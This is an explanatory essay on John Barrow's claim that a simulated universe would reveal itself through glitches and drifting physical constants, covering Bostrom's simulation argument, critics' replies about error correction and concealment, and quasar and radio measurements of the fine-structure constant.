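# John Barrow on Glitches in a Simulated Universe

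## Barrow's essay and the simulation argument behind it, 2001 to 2007

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. In 2003 the British cosmologist John D. Barrow (1952–2020) argued that scientists inside such a simulation should expect to notice glitches, which are sudden events that break the laws they normally observe, and drift, a slow change in a quantity they take to be constant. His essay is only a few pages long and relies on an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though the two men disagree on more points than is apparent from the essay.

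Barrow became professor of mathematical sciences at Cambridge in 1999 and spent much of his career studying whether the constants of nature are constant. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists many papers on the fine-structure constant, the pure number (about 1/137, written α) that sets the strength of electromagnetism. In a 2001 paper, he and seven colleagues reported signs in the light of quasars that α has changed over cosmic time. His essay later proposed such drift as a mark of simulation and cited the 2001 paper as an example of what a simulated astronomer might find.

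According to the same list, New Scientist first printed the essay as "Glitch" in its 7 June 2003 issue, on pages 44 and 45. That year a version with footnotes, *Living in a Simulated Universe*, also appeared on the website where Bostrom collects responses to his argument. Barrow reused the material in *The Infinite Book* (2005), a popular book on infinity, and then in "Living in a simulated universe" (2007), chapter 27 of *Universe or Multiverse?*, a collection edited by the cosmologist Bernard Carr.

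Barrow kept revising the essay. The 2003 web version has nine notes, while the 2007 chapter has twenty-one references, including the philosopher Brian Weatherson's attack on Bostrom's argument, Bostrom's reply, and a 2006 report that a second constant, the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, may also have changed. Barrow also softened his claim that simulated beings should expect glitches and drifts, changing "we conclude" in the 2003 text to "we suggest" in the 2005 book. The physicist Don Page quotes the later wording in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007).

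### Bostrom's argument

The idea of simulated universes with conscious inhabitants is older than *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003). Barrow traces it to his own 1992 book, *Pi in the Sky*. Bostrom added a way to count those inhabitants. He had finished a first version of the paper in May 2001.

Suppose a civilisation reaches technological maturity, the stage at which it has most of the technology that physical law and its resources allow. It could then run ancestor simulations: simulations of its own past, detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. Bostrom puts the cost of simulating the entire mental history of humankind at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and the speed of a computer with the mass of a large planet at about 10⁴² operations per second. One such machine could get through all of human history in a second on less than a millionth of its capacity.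 (His inputs are 100 billion people, 50 years each, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. Multiply them out and the total comes to roughly ten times the figure he prints. With this much room to spare it hardly matters.)

Mature civilisations could therefore make simulated people in numbers that dwarf the real ones. Whether they do is another question, and Bostrom leaves it open. His conclusion, which is the simulation argument proper, is that at least one of these claims is true:

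1. almost no civilisation like ours reaches technological maturity;
2. almost no mature civilisation runs many simulations of its past;
3. we almost certainly live in a simulation.

The arithmetic is short. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach maturity, $f_I$ the fraction of mature ones with an interest in running ancestor simulations, and $N_I$ the average number that an interested civilisation runs. For each real history there are then, on average, $f_P f_I N_I$ simulated ones, and Bostrom takes each to hold as many people as a real one. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

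$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\, f_I\, N_I}{f_P\, f_I\, N_I + 1}$$

where the 1 stands for the real history. Say that one civilisation in ten reaches maturity, that one mature civilisation in a hundred takes an interest, and that each interested one runs a million simulations. The product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, so the simulated fraction is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent. To bring it down to a half, the product has to fall to 1, which here means that only one mature civilisation in 100,000 takes an interest. Bostrom thinks $N_I$ is far larger than a million. Only a value of $f_P$ or $f_I$ very close to zero can then keep $f_{sim}$ away from one, and those two escapes are the first and second claims on the list. (On *The Simulation Argument*, his website, Bostrom lists a later paper that reports a bug in the original reasoning and offers two repairs, each of which preserves the conclusion.)

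Bostrom argues that if a fraction *x* of all people like us live in simulations, and we have no information about which group we belong to, we should put the chance that we live in one at *x*. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. Someone who knows that 30 per cent of people carry it, and who has never been tested, should put their own chance of carrying it at 30 per cent.

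The condition about information matters for Barrow's argument. If simulated worlds tend to show glitches and drift, then a long record without either is information about which group we belong to, and it counts to some degree against our living in a simulation. Bostrom's last step holds unchanged only if simulated experience contains no sign that it is simulated.

The simulation argument assumes that a computer could be conscious. Philosophers call this assumption substrate-independence. It holds that a mind needs the right sort of computational structure, whether neurons or silicon chips supply it. Bostrom relies on a modest form of it, in which a computer that copied the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would have experiences. He describes this as widely accepted and takes it as given. Barrow does not discuss the assumption, but conscious life evolves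 in the simulations he describes.

Page considers this the weakest assumption in the argument. He compares it to the cargo cults of the South Pacific, whose members saw aircraft bring cargo to wartime airfields, then built their own airfields and waited for cargo that never came. He thinks we know as little about what suffices for consciousness as they knew about air freight. If he is right, most simulated people may have no experiences, and since we do have them, we are probably not simulated. Page does not claim to disprove the assumption, and he acknowledges that he does not know what else consciousness requires. But anyone who shares his doubt can set aside Bostrom's third claim without looking for a glitch.

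### Where Barrow departs from Bostrom

Barrow summarizes Bostrom's position as saying that a thinking being "is more likely to be in a simulated reality than a real one". This is roughly Bostrom's third claim, and it leaves out the other two. Bostrom recommends dividing belief about equally among the three, which gives the simulation hypothesis about a one-in-three chance. He says on his website that he does not accept that simulated people outnumber real ones, because we lack grounds for ruling out any of the alternatives.

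Barrow was not alone in this reading. When New Scientist first covered the argument, Brooks (2002) wrote in *Life's a sim and then you're deleted* that by Bostrom's reckoning we could well be living inside a simulation. Bostrom's own popular article, *Playthings of a higher mind* (2003), lent itself to the same reading. In it, three weeks before "Glitch" came out, he wrote that perhaps the most startling lesson of his argument was a "significant probability" that the reader lives in a computer simulation. A probability of one in three is significant but still below one half. Barrow gets past one half by assuming that once a civilisation can simulate universes, fake ones "will proliferate", whereas Bostrom's second claim is that they may not.

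The misreading has a limited effect on Barrow's argument because his conclusion is conditional. He says that if we live in a simulation, we should expect flaws, and that could be true whether the chance that we do is one in three or one in a million.

A disagreement about what the simulators compute goes deeper. Barrow's simulators begin with physics. They watch stars and planetary systems form, add the rules of biochemistry, and then follow the evolution of life and the growth of civilisations, much as we watch generations of fruit flies. Bostrom thinks a simulation of the whole universe down to the quantum level is out of reach unless somebody discovers radically new physics, and also unnecessary. The simulators need only keep the people inside from noticing irregularities. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. Distant stars can be highly compressed sketches,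 and the view through an electron microscope can be filled in when someone is about to look. Computers are an exception, since their users can check the results, so the simulation may have to track them down to single logic elements. (Bostrom also thinks the simulators could conceal a mistake after the fact.)

This difference matters for glitches and drift because errors in the laws of nature can build up slowly only if the computer actually runs those laws, over long periods and across the whole simulated world. Barrow's simulators do this, but Bostrom's mostly don't need to.

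### Why the essay stands in a book on multiverses

Bostrom's argument works with a single universe. Barrow came to it from cosmology, where the live question around 2003 was whether there are many.

A multiverse is a large collection of universes, or of regions so remote from one another that they are effectively separate universes, in which the constants of physics can take different values. It could explain why our own universe suits life so well. *Multiverse Cosmological Models*, a 2004 review by the physicist Paul Davies, gives examples of how narrow the margins for life look. If the strong nuclear force were about 4 per cent stronger, the young universe would have turned all its hydrogen into helium, leaving none for water or for stars like the Sun. With enough universes and enough variety, some will suit life by chance, and living observers can only find themselves in one of those.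 Davies cites an estimate that string theory allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰ different versions of low-energy physics. In *Inconstant Constants*, a 2005 article for Scientific American, Barrow and the astronomer John Webb wrote that we have to remain open to our universe being one of many.

Barrow argues that if all possible universes exist, some of them contain civilisations with enough computing power to simulate other universes, and the simulated universes soon outnumber the real ones. The astronomer Martin Rees drew a similar inference in *In the Matrix*, on the website Edge.

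In *A Brief History of the Multiverse*, a New York Times article of 12 April 2003, Davies used the inference to argue against the multiverse itself. He reasoned that for every original world there would be a "stupendous number" of virtual ones, some containing machines that simulate further worlds. We would then probably be living in a virtual world and could no longer hope for sure knowledge of the universe. Davies took this as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the multiverse theory. His argument can be taken further, because we could also no longer claim to know the physics that made a multiverse look plausible.

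The argument has a gap. Bostrom's formula uses fractions, and adding more universes does not by itself raise the fraction of civilisations that survive to maturity or that want to simulate anything. A multiverse may well guarantee that some civilisation somewhere runs simulations, but a believer in the multiverse can still hold that mature civilisations almost never run them, although Page reads Davies as denying this.

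A *reductio* also persuades only those who find the consequence absurd, and Barrow seems to have found it as funny as it was absurd. He observes that some cosmologists had suggested the multiverse to avoid concluding that a Grand Designer made the universe for life, but that simulators brought back gods in unlimited numbers, able to set the laws of their worlds, change them, or shut the worlds down. Later that year, Davies (2003) complained in a newspaper article of 23 September that simulators could invent any pseudo-laws they pleased and keep changing them, which would reduce science to a charade. Barrow granted them the same power and asked whether anyone inside the simulation would notice the changes. Carr's book ends with Barrow's chapter followed by Davies's.

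### From a simulation to visible flaws

Barrow thinks simulators will be tempted to take shortcuts. His example is a Disney film that shows light reflecting off a lake. The animators use rules of thumb that look right as long as nobody looks too closely, because calculating the reflections from quantum electrodynamics, the full theory of light and matter, would take an enormous amount of computing. Simulators who wanted only entertainment would have the same economic motive, and Barrow expects their shortcuts to cause occasional "tell-tale problems" that might be visible from inside the simulation.

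Barrow does not say what such a problem would look like. Presumably a simulated physicist who analysed the light from that lake would find that it did not obey the optics that holds elsewhere. That is closer to a glitch than to drift, because it would appear only where someone happened to point an instrument, and a shortcut of this kind would not make a physical constant change slowly over billions of years. It is also the only part of his case that fits Bostrom's simulators, who save computation by faking most of the world.

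Barrow argues that even simulators who scrupulously program real laws of nature would probably have incomplete knowledge of those laws, and that their knowledge may contain errors. Because the civilisation is advanced, the errors would be subtle, and the simulation would run smoothly for a long time. But the small flaws would gradually accumulate and compound until the simulation ceased to compute, unless the simulators patched the program or its laws while it was running. Barrow compares these patches to the updates that a home computer receives. In such a world, he says, the laws would occasionally seem to break down, and astronomers might find that their so-called constants were very slowly changing.

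It is not obvious why a mistaken law would show up in this way. The inhabitants have never seen the simulators' physics, so a law that was wrong by the simulators' standard but ran consistently would just be the inhabitants' law. Barrow needs the mistakes to conflict with one another, and he seems to know it. He writes that "logical contradictions will inevitably arise", and in the 2005 book he imagines a simulation whose laws are not quite consistent with one another. But he works through no example and gives no reason why a contradiction between two laws would cause a gradual change in α rather than a crash. Patches complicate the prediction further, because an update to the laws is itself abrupt. The same simulation could show drift while errors accumulate and then a glitch when the simulators intervene.

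Barrow's argument for glitches relies mainly on error correction. An error-correcting code stores data with enough redundancy that a machine can find and reverse errors. The simplest kind stores every digit three times, so 1 becomes 111. If damage turns this into 101, the machine changes the 0 back to 1 to match the other two copies. Barrow's example is the genetic code. Without the mechanisms that identify and correct mistakes in it, he notes, errors would accumulate and we would not last long. Designers of complex computer systems build in similar protection, and he expects simulators to apply it to the simulation as a whole. Corrections would then occasionally reset the state of the simulated world or its laws. To scientists inside the simulation, a correction would look like a mysterious sudden change that broke the laws they were used to.

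The genetic example supports Barrow less than it seems to, because cells constantly repair their DNA without our feeling it. In the three-digit code, someone who reads the data after the vote can't tell that one copy was wrong. Inhabitants would notice a correction only if the error had lasted long enough for them to observe it and take it for normal, so that the correction looked like a violation. Barrow may have had such delays in mind, since he also lets flaws go unrepaired for long periods, but he does not say how often a correction would come late.

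Barrow also expects simulated creatures to be about as complex as the most complex lifeless structures in their world, an idea he connects with Stephen Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence. He proposes no way to test this and does not use it in reaching his conclusion about glitches and drift.

### Botched worlds

In *The Infinite Book* Barrow set his conclusion beside a passage by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who was mocking the argument that a well-made world proves a perfect maker. Hume wrote that we may admire a carpenter's ingenuity when we see a fine ship, then discover that he was a "stupid mechanic" who copied an art that others had improved through ages of trial and mistake. Many worlds might likewise have been "botched and bungled" before this one, or this one might be the first crude attempt of an infant deity who abandoned it in shame. Barrow replaces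 Hume's deities with simulators and gets a realm of simulated universes, "some good, some promising, others defective". The passage supports his case because glitches are hard to believe in if the simulators are assumed to be fully competent, and Hume had already shown how little reason there is to assume that of a world's maker.

Barrow also discusses advice from the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that people who might be living in a simulation should live more for today and be entertaining, so that the simulators would keep them running. Barrow is not persuaded, because the best way to behave depends on what the simulators value, and they might prefer a martyr for a good cause to a celebrity.

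The effect on science worried him more. He writes that a simulated scientist trying to understand the world would find the situation "rather de-motivating", because anything could happen without reason. If most worlds are virtual, their laws may be illusory, and we could end up knowing nothing at all.

This is hard to reconcile with his own proposal. We can notice a glitch only if the laws otherwise hold, and detecting drift requires instruments that stay reliable for decades. If anything could happen, no event would be evidence of simulators or of anything else. His proposal therefore requires simulated worlds that are reliable nearly all the time. Bostrom never thought the danger was so great. He wrote that even someone who accepts the third claim should go on making plans and predictions for tomorrow, and that the best guide to how the simulators have set up our world is ordinary empirical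 study of the universe we see.

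## Would a simulation's errors be noticed? Replies from 2003 to 2025

The people who answered Barrow mostly accept that a simulation could contain errors, but they doubt that anyone inside would notice one. The strength of their replies depends on how an error would reach the inhabitants, and Barrow explains little about that.

If a simulation ran a wrong law consistently, its inhabitants would take it for an ordinary law of nature. Barrow's argument that glitches would be noticeable therefore requires laws that conflict, a computation that becomes unstable, or simulators who change the program while it runs.

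Conflicting laws in a simulation's program may not look like errors to physicists inside it. Suppose that two particles should bounce apart under one rule and pass through each other under another. The computer still has to produce one outcome. If the rule that runs last always determines that outcome, the physicists will find an odd but dependable law. They would see a violation only if the outcome depended on something outside their physics, such as how busy the computer was. The computer scientists Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, describe similar-looking failures in video games, where objects pass through each other when they should collide, or stop dead where there is no obstacle.

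A patch is the most direct route. A physicist with dated records could spot the change, unless the simulators rewrote the records as well.

### Rounding errors

The remaining issue is unstable computation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, still lists rounding errors in how physical laws are executed among the signs of a simulation. Rounding errors arise because a computer stores a limited number of digits for each number, so each step of a calculation can be slightly off.

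Take a number close to one, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ at each step, and 10²⁰ steps. If every error has the same sign, they add up to

$$10^{-16} \times 10^{20} = 10^{4}$$

and the number is ruined. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

$$10^{-16} \times \sqrt{10^{20}} = 10^{-6}$$

So the same computer, running for the same time, could wreck its world or leave it accurate to one part in a million.

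Spread over the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang, 10²⁰ steps is only about 230 per second, far too few to simulate real physics. With one step for every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which present theories of space and time break down), there would be about 8 × 10⁶⁰ steps, and even random errors would swamp the result. But the simulators could get back to an accuracy of one part in a million by carrying 37 decimal places instead of 16, or 67 if the errors all had the same sign. Even 67 places would take only roughly four times the memory for each number, so rounding errors would be noticeable only if the simulators were careless or very short of memory.

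Rounding would not necessarily change the constants either. A program can store the value of α once and read it at every step without recomputing it, so the value stays the same. Rounding alters the quantities that the program keeps updating, such as the positions of planets. It could make α drift only if the program kept recalculating α, perhaps because α depended on a field that changed with time. A memory error in the stored value would change α suddenly, which would be a glitch rather than a drift.

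An unstable computation sometimes stops. In The Conversation's *Alert you may be living in a simulated universe*, a scientist who runs synthetic universes writes that these simulations can halt when the disk fills up or the memory fails. Nobody inside would notice a halt if the simulators then resumed from the same point.

### When error correction fails

An error-correcting code that works produces no glitch, so Barrow needs codes that fail or act late. The three-copy code, known as a repetition code, copes with one damaged copy but not with two. If two fail before the next check, 111 becomes 001, the majority is 0, and the machine "repairs" the one good copy to match the two bad ones. If each copy has a chance *p* of flipping between checks, the chance of this is

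$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

For *p* of one in a million, that is three in a trillion. A world that needed 10²⁰ stored digits would still have 300 million wrong ones at every check. With seven copies of each digit, four have to fail together, and the same world would get about one wrong digit in every 300 checks. Simulators can make failures as rare as they like, but this requires more memory and frequent checking. These calculations assume that copies fail independently. If a fault hit several neighbouring copies at once, the vote would fail far more often.

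Human engineers have underestimated this problem. According to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of reproducibility in high-performance computing, a large field study found errors in more than 8 per cent of memory modules in a given year, with error rates far higher than people had assumed. Processors can also make errors that nobody detects.

Alexander (2018), in *A type of simulation which some experimental evidence suggests we don't live in*, describes a way to look for uncorrected errors in the simulators' own memory. Suppose the value of each bit in our computers is stored in a bit in theirs. A particle in our world can flip our bit, but if a particle in their world flips the corresponding bit, we would see an error with no cause in our world. Rock can shield our computers from our particles, but it can't shield theirs. Alexander used data from an experiment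 that other researchers published in 1996. They ran 864 memory modules on the second floor of a building for 4,671 hours and recorded 24 errors, then ran the same modules in a vault under about 20 metres of rock for 5,863 hours and recorded none.

If particles in the simulators' world had caused all 24 errors, the vault should have produced about 30. The result is therefore good evidence against a high rate of outside errors, but much weaker evidence against a low one. At a tenth of the rate needed to explain all 24 errors, the vault would have produced three on average, and none about one time in twenty. A decent error-correcting code would keep the simulators' rate far below even that. Alexander stresses that he has excluded only one very specific type of simulation, and it is one whose builders did not protect their memory from errors.

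### Brain editing, rollback and rendering on demand

Bostrom had an answer to Barrow in his 2003 paper, before Barrow's essay appeared. He imagines a director with enough computing power to track the beliefs of everyone in the simulation at all times. If somebody notices an anomaly, the director can edit that person's brain, or rewind the simulated world by a few seconds and run it again so that the anomaly never happens.

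Editing is messier than rollback because the simulators have to change everything that holds a trace of the event, including the notebook, the detector's data file and any colleague who heard about it. Rollback removes all the traces together. A random memory error probably won't recur on the second run, but a programming error will unless the simulators also change the program or the circumstances.

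Both remedies suit glitches better than drift. A glitch happens at a definite moment, so the simulators have a clear point to return to. Drift is gradual, and astronomers might recognise it only after decades of measurement. Rerunning a few seconds wouldn't be enough by then. The simulators would have to rerun those decades, or alter the archives of many observatories and the memories of everyone who had used them, though Bostrom's director could presumably do even that.

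Soon after "Glitch" came out, a programmer replied online that Barrow had overlooked rollback, an ordinary software technique. Even computer games let players return to a saved position, he argued, so a machine able to simulate a universe would surely have it too. He added that time in the simulation is separate from time in the computer, so the simulators could notice a fault, go back to before it arose, fix it and run the simulation forward again. The inhabitants would remember only the corrected history.

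The programmer also answered Barrow's example of the Disney lake with rendering on demand. The program can draw a plain glare on the water and calculate the light properly only when somebody studies it. If that works, studying the water would not reveal the shortcut.

Details computed late must agree with everything that anyone has already measured, though. Bostrom thinks sensory input would take little computation to supply, since a person takes in only about 10⁸ bits a second. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard object that the amount of input doesn't show how much computation is needed to get it right. By that reasoning, they write, chess would be easy because a game can end in only three ways. Their test case is the fractional quantum Hall effect, a collective behaviour of electrons that ordinary computers seem unable to simulate efficiently. A physicist who measures it expects the correct numbers,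 which a simpler approximation might not supply. Their objection implies that rendering on demand would take more computation, but it doesn't show that the method fails, and they still think simulators would most likely choose a simulation with variable detail.

In Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* (2020), Houman Owhadi, a specialist in computational mathematics at Caltech, argues that simulators with infinite computing power could provide any degree of realism. He concludes that anyone who hopes to detect a simulation has to assume that its resources are limited.

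### Page's puzzle

In 2007, Page accepted Barrow's prediction and made it stronger. He wrote that he would expect "even more chaos" if the future counterparts of today's teenagers do much of the simulating. Since we have observed no glitches, drift or chaos, he thought we might look for a reason why we haven't.

Page does not include concealment among the reasons he discusses. He mentions the first two of Bostrom's three claims, and Davies's view that neither would help in a multiverse, but he prefers to doubt that simulated beings are conscious. In his framework, a separate law connects physical states to experience, and a complete theory must include that law as well as the physics. He sees no reason why the law should apply equally to a brain and a computer's copy of it. If it doesn't, glitchy simulations could be extremely common without containing anyone conscious who could notice the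 glitches.

The missing glitches don't favour Page's explanation over careful simulators or no simulators at all, since any of the three would account for them. The plausibility of Page's explanation depends on his view of consciousness, which he held for other reasons.

### Glitches in nested simulations

Simulated civilisations might run their own simulations, putting some people several levels below the original world. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a 2023 paper in the journal Analysis, asks whether a world without glitches must be near the top. It gives two sources of glitches, avoidable programming mistakes and shortages of computing power, and both get worse at deeper levels. A fault in one simulation can disturb those running inside it, and every further level adds to the load on the original computer.

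The paper argues that a world without glitches could still be deeply nested, because each civilisation can run many simulations. Suppose, for illustration, that every civilisation runs ten, that half of the simulations at each level stay free of glitches, and that a fault in one spoils everything below it. There are then 5 clean simulations at the first level, 25 at the second and 125 at the third, so most clean worlds are deep, even though a deep world is more likely to be faulty. If only one simulation in twenty stayed clean, the numbers would halve at each level and most clean worlds would be shallow. The result depends on whether the number of simulations per civilisation, multiplied by the fraction that stay clean, is greater than one. The paper concludes that nobody has a reliable way to estimate this, so our lack of glitches tells us little about our level.

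Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard give a reason to doubt the branching. Each level runs on computing power from the level above, and some of that power is wasted at every step. On their assumptions, the total population shrinks from each level to the next, probably by more than half. If they are right, branching can't make up for the extra glitches, and a record free of glitches suggests that any simulation we live in is shallow.

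### Reports of glitches

Some people say they have seen glitches. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, is "very skeptical" of such reports. We should expect to hear them occasionally whether or not we live in a simulation, because people hallucinate, misremember, misinterpret and lie. He thinks these would be the most plausible explanations even inside a simulation. On Bostrom's account, the reports are about equally likely either way, so they provide little evidence that we live in one.

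That argument answers the case of the person who saw the same cat walk past twice. It has less force against the evidence Barrow had in mind, a change in a physical constant that astronomers measure with instruments and other groups can check. Instruments and analyses also go wrong, but independent teams can find those mistakes, while nobody can check a private memory in the same way.

Bostrom also repeats the argument that simulators could hide errors. If they were able to create conscious people, they could also avoid anomalies, stop them from having visible effects, or edit the witnesses afterwards. He points out that our brains usually keep us from realising we are dreaming, even though dreams are full of impossible events. In the 2025 version, a superintelligent AI whose makers have had "eons" to perfect their methods invents details as needed and smooths over inconsistencies.

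### Simulators who don't hide their errors

This shows that skilled simulators could hide their errors if they wanted to, and Bostrom's claim carries the same condition. Some simulators might not care whether we notice, and others might be curious to see what a civilisation does when a law of nature breaks. Concealment also requires constant monitoring, because the simulators have to find out that a person has noticed something before the news spreads. It also takes skill that the first simulators may not have had. Barrow was thinking partly of the "early generations" of simulators, while Bostrom's have had a long time to practise.

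In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) argue that simulations that need few resources should outnumber those that need many, and may have weaker control over glitches. They expect glitches to accumulate in abandoned simulations. But they think an attentive host who has run a simulation many times will have removed most of its bugs, and that a host can always rewind a simulation to correct errors. Their paper therefore supports Barrow's view only if neglect is common, and they don't estimate how common it is.

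Even attentive simulators may have reason to leave the inhabitants' minds alone. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, points out that changing a research simulation partway through can make it irrelevant to the question under study. To learn what caused the First World War, historians would need to run many histories from different starting conditions and compare them. A run in which someone had rewritten people's beliefs would be poor data. Greene is discussing simulations that might start simulations of their own, but the same problem applies to editing inhabitants' brains.

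This supports Barrow less than it first seems to. Greene notes that programmers today usually find it simpler and safer to restart a faulty program than to modify it. A researcher running millions of simulations could discard any that went wrong. The inhabitants might see a glitch, but they would have little time to report it before their simulation ended. Nearly everyone in such simulations would then live at a time when nobody had yet seen a glitch, as we do.

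### How much the absence of glitches counts

A clean record counts against the simulation hypothesis to some degree, and Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard point to Bayes' rule as the way to work out how much. Let *p* be the probability of the simulation hypothesis before we consider glitches, and let *g* be the fraction of simulated people who would have seen one by now. If nobody in an unsimulated world ever sees a glitch, the probability after a clean record is

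$$\frac{p(1-g)}{p(1-g) + (1-p)}$$

An illustrative value for *p* is 20 per cent, a figure that *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to Bostrom. If half of simulated people would have seen a glitch, not having seen one lowers the probability to about 11 per cent (0.10/(0.10 + 0.80)). If only 1 per cent would have, the probability falls to 19.8 per cent. Even if 99 per cent would have, it is still about 0.25 per cent.

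Nobody knows the value of *g*. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard call such factors "virtually impossible to evaluate", and Barrow and his critics disagree mainly about this number. The starting figure is also uncertain. When the astronomer David Kipping began a similar calculation at one half, Bostrom told Scientific American that one could divide up the possibilities differently and "get any result one wishes".

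The loss falls only on simulations that would have shown a glitch by now. The philosopher David Chalmers, in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, separates perfect simulations, which follow the laws of physics faithfully, from imperfect ones, which allow approximations and exceptions. Suppose that 10 of the 20 per cent is for simulations that would have shown a glitch by now, and 10 is for those that would not, either because they are perfect or because their makers hide the flaws. A clean record reduces the first 10 to zero and raises the second to about 11. The longer we go without seeing a glitch, the less likely we are to live in the kind of simulation Barrow described, and the chance that we live in Bostrom's kind rises very slightly.

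## Do the constants of nature drift? Measurements from 2001 to 2026

Since the 2001 paper that Barrow cited as his example of drift, physicists have kept checking whether α changes, almost always for reasons unrelated to simulations.

The fine-structure constant combines the charge of the electron *e*, the speed of light *c*, Planck's constant ħ and the electric constant ε₀:

$$\alpha = \frac{e^2}{4\pi\varepsilon_0\hbar c} \approx 0.00729735 \approx \frac{1}{137}$$

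The units cancel in a pure number, so a drift in its value can't be an artefact of the units. A change in the measured speed of light, however, might come from a change in the metre or the second.

### Reading α in old light

Quasars are the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. Their light passes through clouds of gas on its way to us, and atoms in the gas absorb particular wavelengths, leaving dark lines in the spectrum. The positions of those lines depend on the value of α when the light was absorbed, billions of years ago.

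Astronomers extract α with the many-multiplet method, which compares lines from several elements in the same cloud. The expansion of the universe stretches all the lines by the same factor, 1 + *z*, where *z* is the redshift. A different α would shift them by different amounts. With the stretching removed, each line has the wavenumber (the inverse of its wavelength)

$$\omega_z = \omega_0 + q_1\left[\left(\frac{\alpha_z}{\alpha_0}\right)^2 - 1\right] + q_2\left[\left(\frac{\alpha_z}{\alpha_0}\right)^4 - 1\right]$$

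where ω₀ is the laboratory value, α_z is the constant in the cloud, α₀ is the constant today, and theorists calculate *q*₁ and *q*₂ for each line. If α has not changed, both brackets are zero and every line matches the laboratory. If it has, magnesium lines barely move and serve as an anchor, while iron lines move much further. Some lines of nickel, chromium and zinc move in opposite directions, which helps to separate a real change from a stretched wavelength scale. A computer then fits all the lines together, adjusting the redshift, the temperature and turbulence of the gas, and α until the model matches the spectrum.

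Webb, Murphy and colleagues (2001), in *Further Evidence for Cosmological Evolution of the Fine Structure Constant*, applied this method to 49 clouds that they had observed with the Keck telescope in Hawaii. They added 21 clouds in which they compared pairs of silicon lines, an older and less sensitive technique, and two radio measurements. The 70 optical clouds gave

$$\frac{\Delta\alpha}{\alpha} = (-0.72 \pm 0.18)\times 10^{-5}$$

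so α appeared to have been about 7 parts per million (ppm) smaller in the past. Random error alone would produce a deviation that large about once in 24,000 tries. Nearly all the evidence came from the 49 many-multiplet clouds, since the silicon and radio samples were each consistent with no change.

*Characterization of the ESPRESSO Line-Spread Function* (2024) states that reliably detecting a 1 ppm change requires an instrument with wavelength distortions below about 20 metres per second, expressed as a velocity. On that scale, the 2001 signal corresponds to roughly 145 metres per second, about a fiftieth of the Keck spectrograph's resolution of 7 kilometres per second. Averaging over many lines can reach such precision, but only if the wavelength scale is accurate. *Cosmology and Life*, an early review, reported that the astronomer John Bahcall and colleagues seriously doubted that the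 method could reach one part in 100,000.

Evidence from Oklo in Gabon counted against a steady drift from the start. A uranium deposit there ran as a natural nuclear reactor about 1.8 billion years ago, and the isotopes it left behind depend on the value of α at the time. Webb and colleagues quoted a limit from Oklo of (−0.4 ± 1.4) × 10⁻⁸. If α had been rising steadily for ten billion years, it should have been lower at Oklo by about 130 × 10⁻⁸. Webb's team replied that the change need not have been steady, that their own data showed no variation at redshifts below about 1, and that the Oklo limit assumes the strong nuclear force has stayed constant.

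### How the quasar evidence weakened

The claim then changed from a variation in time to a variation across the sky. Webb's group added 151 clouds observed with the Very Large Telescope (VLT) in Chile to 128 observed with Keck, according to Muller, Beelen and colleagues (2025) in *A sub-ppm upper limit on the cosmological variations of the fine structure constant*. In 2011 the group reported a dipole, with α larger towards one side of the sky and smaller towards the other. Its amplitude was 8 ± 2 ppm, four standard errors from zero (4σ).

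But the two telescopes look mostly at different parts of the sky, so a difference between their spectrographs can look like a difference between directions. Astronomers later checked both instruments against sunlight reflected from asteroids and the light of Sun-like stars, whose spectra they know well. They found that calibration with the usual lamps had left distortions in the wavelength scale. Quasar light can also enter a spectrograph's slit slightly off-centre, which shifts the spectral lines too. Muller and colleagues consider errors of this kind the most likely explanation for the earlier hints of variation.

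Magnesium, the anchor in 28 of the 2001 clouds, posed a separate problem because its three stable isotopes absorb at slightly different wavelengths. The usual analysis assumes that ancient clouds contained these isotopes in the same proportions as the Earth. *The Mystery of Alpha and the Isotopes* (2024) tests the extreme case of clouds with none of the heavier isotopes. A similar test by Webb and colleagues in 2001 strengthened their result to about −9.6 ppm. But clouds with more heavy magnesium than the Earth would shift the result in the other direction and could imitate a smaller α. *Fundamental constants* (2024), a review by the physicist Jean-Philippe Uzan, lists magnesium isotopes as a possible cause of the signal, and *Searching for new physics using high precision absorption spectroscopy* (2024) advises astronomers to avoid magnesium unless they know the isotope mix.

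ESPRESSO, a newer spectrograph on the VLT, takes in light through optical fibres, which removes much of the slit problem. Muller and colleagues quote its 2022 result for a cloud at redshift 1.15 as 1.3 ± 1.3 ppm, with a further 0.4 ppm of possible systematic error. The result is consistent with no change and hard to reconcile with a deficit of 7 ppm, but it comes from a single line of sight.

The tightest limit comes from radio astronomy. Muller and colleagues used the ALMA array in Chile to observe two molecules, CH and water, in a galaxy that lies in front of the quasar PKS 1830−211. The CH lines respond to α and the water line does not, so a change in α would make the two molecules appear to move at different speeds:

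$$\frac{\delta v}{c} = 1.6\,\frac{\Delta\alpha}{\alpha} + 0.8\,\frac{\Delta\mu}{\mu}$$

Here δ*v* is the apparent difference in speed and μ is the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. If μ stayed fixed, an α 7.2 ppm lower than today's would produce a difference of about 3.5 kilometres per second. The measured difference was 0.048 ± 0.028 kilometres per second. Combined with an independent limit on μ, this means that α differed from today's value by less than 0.55 ppm (3σ) about seven billion years ago.

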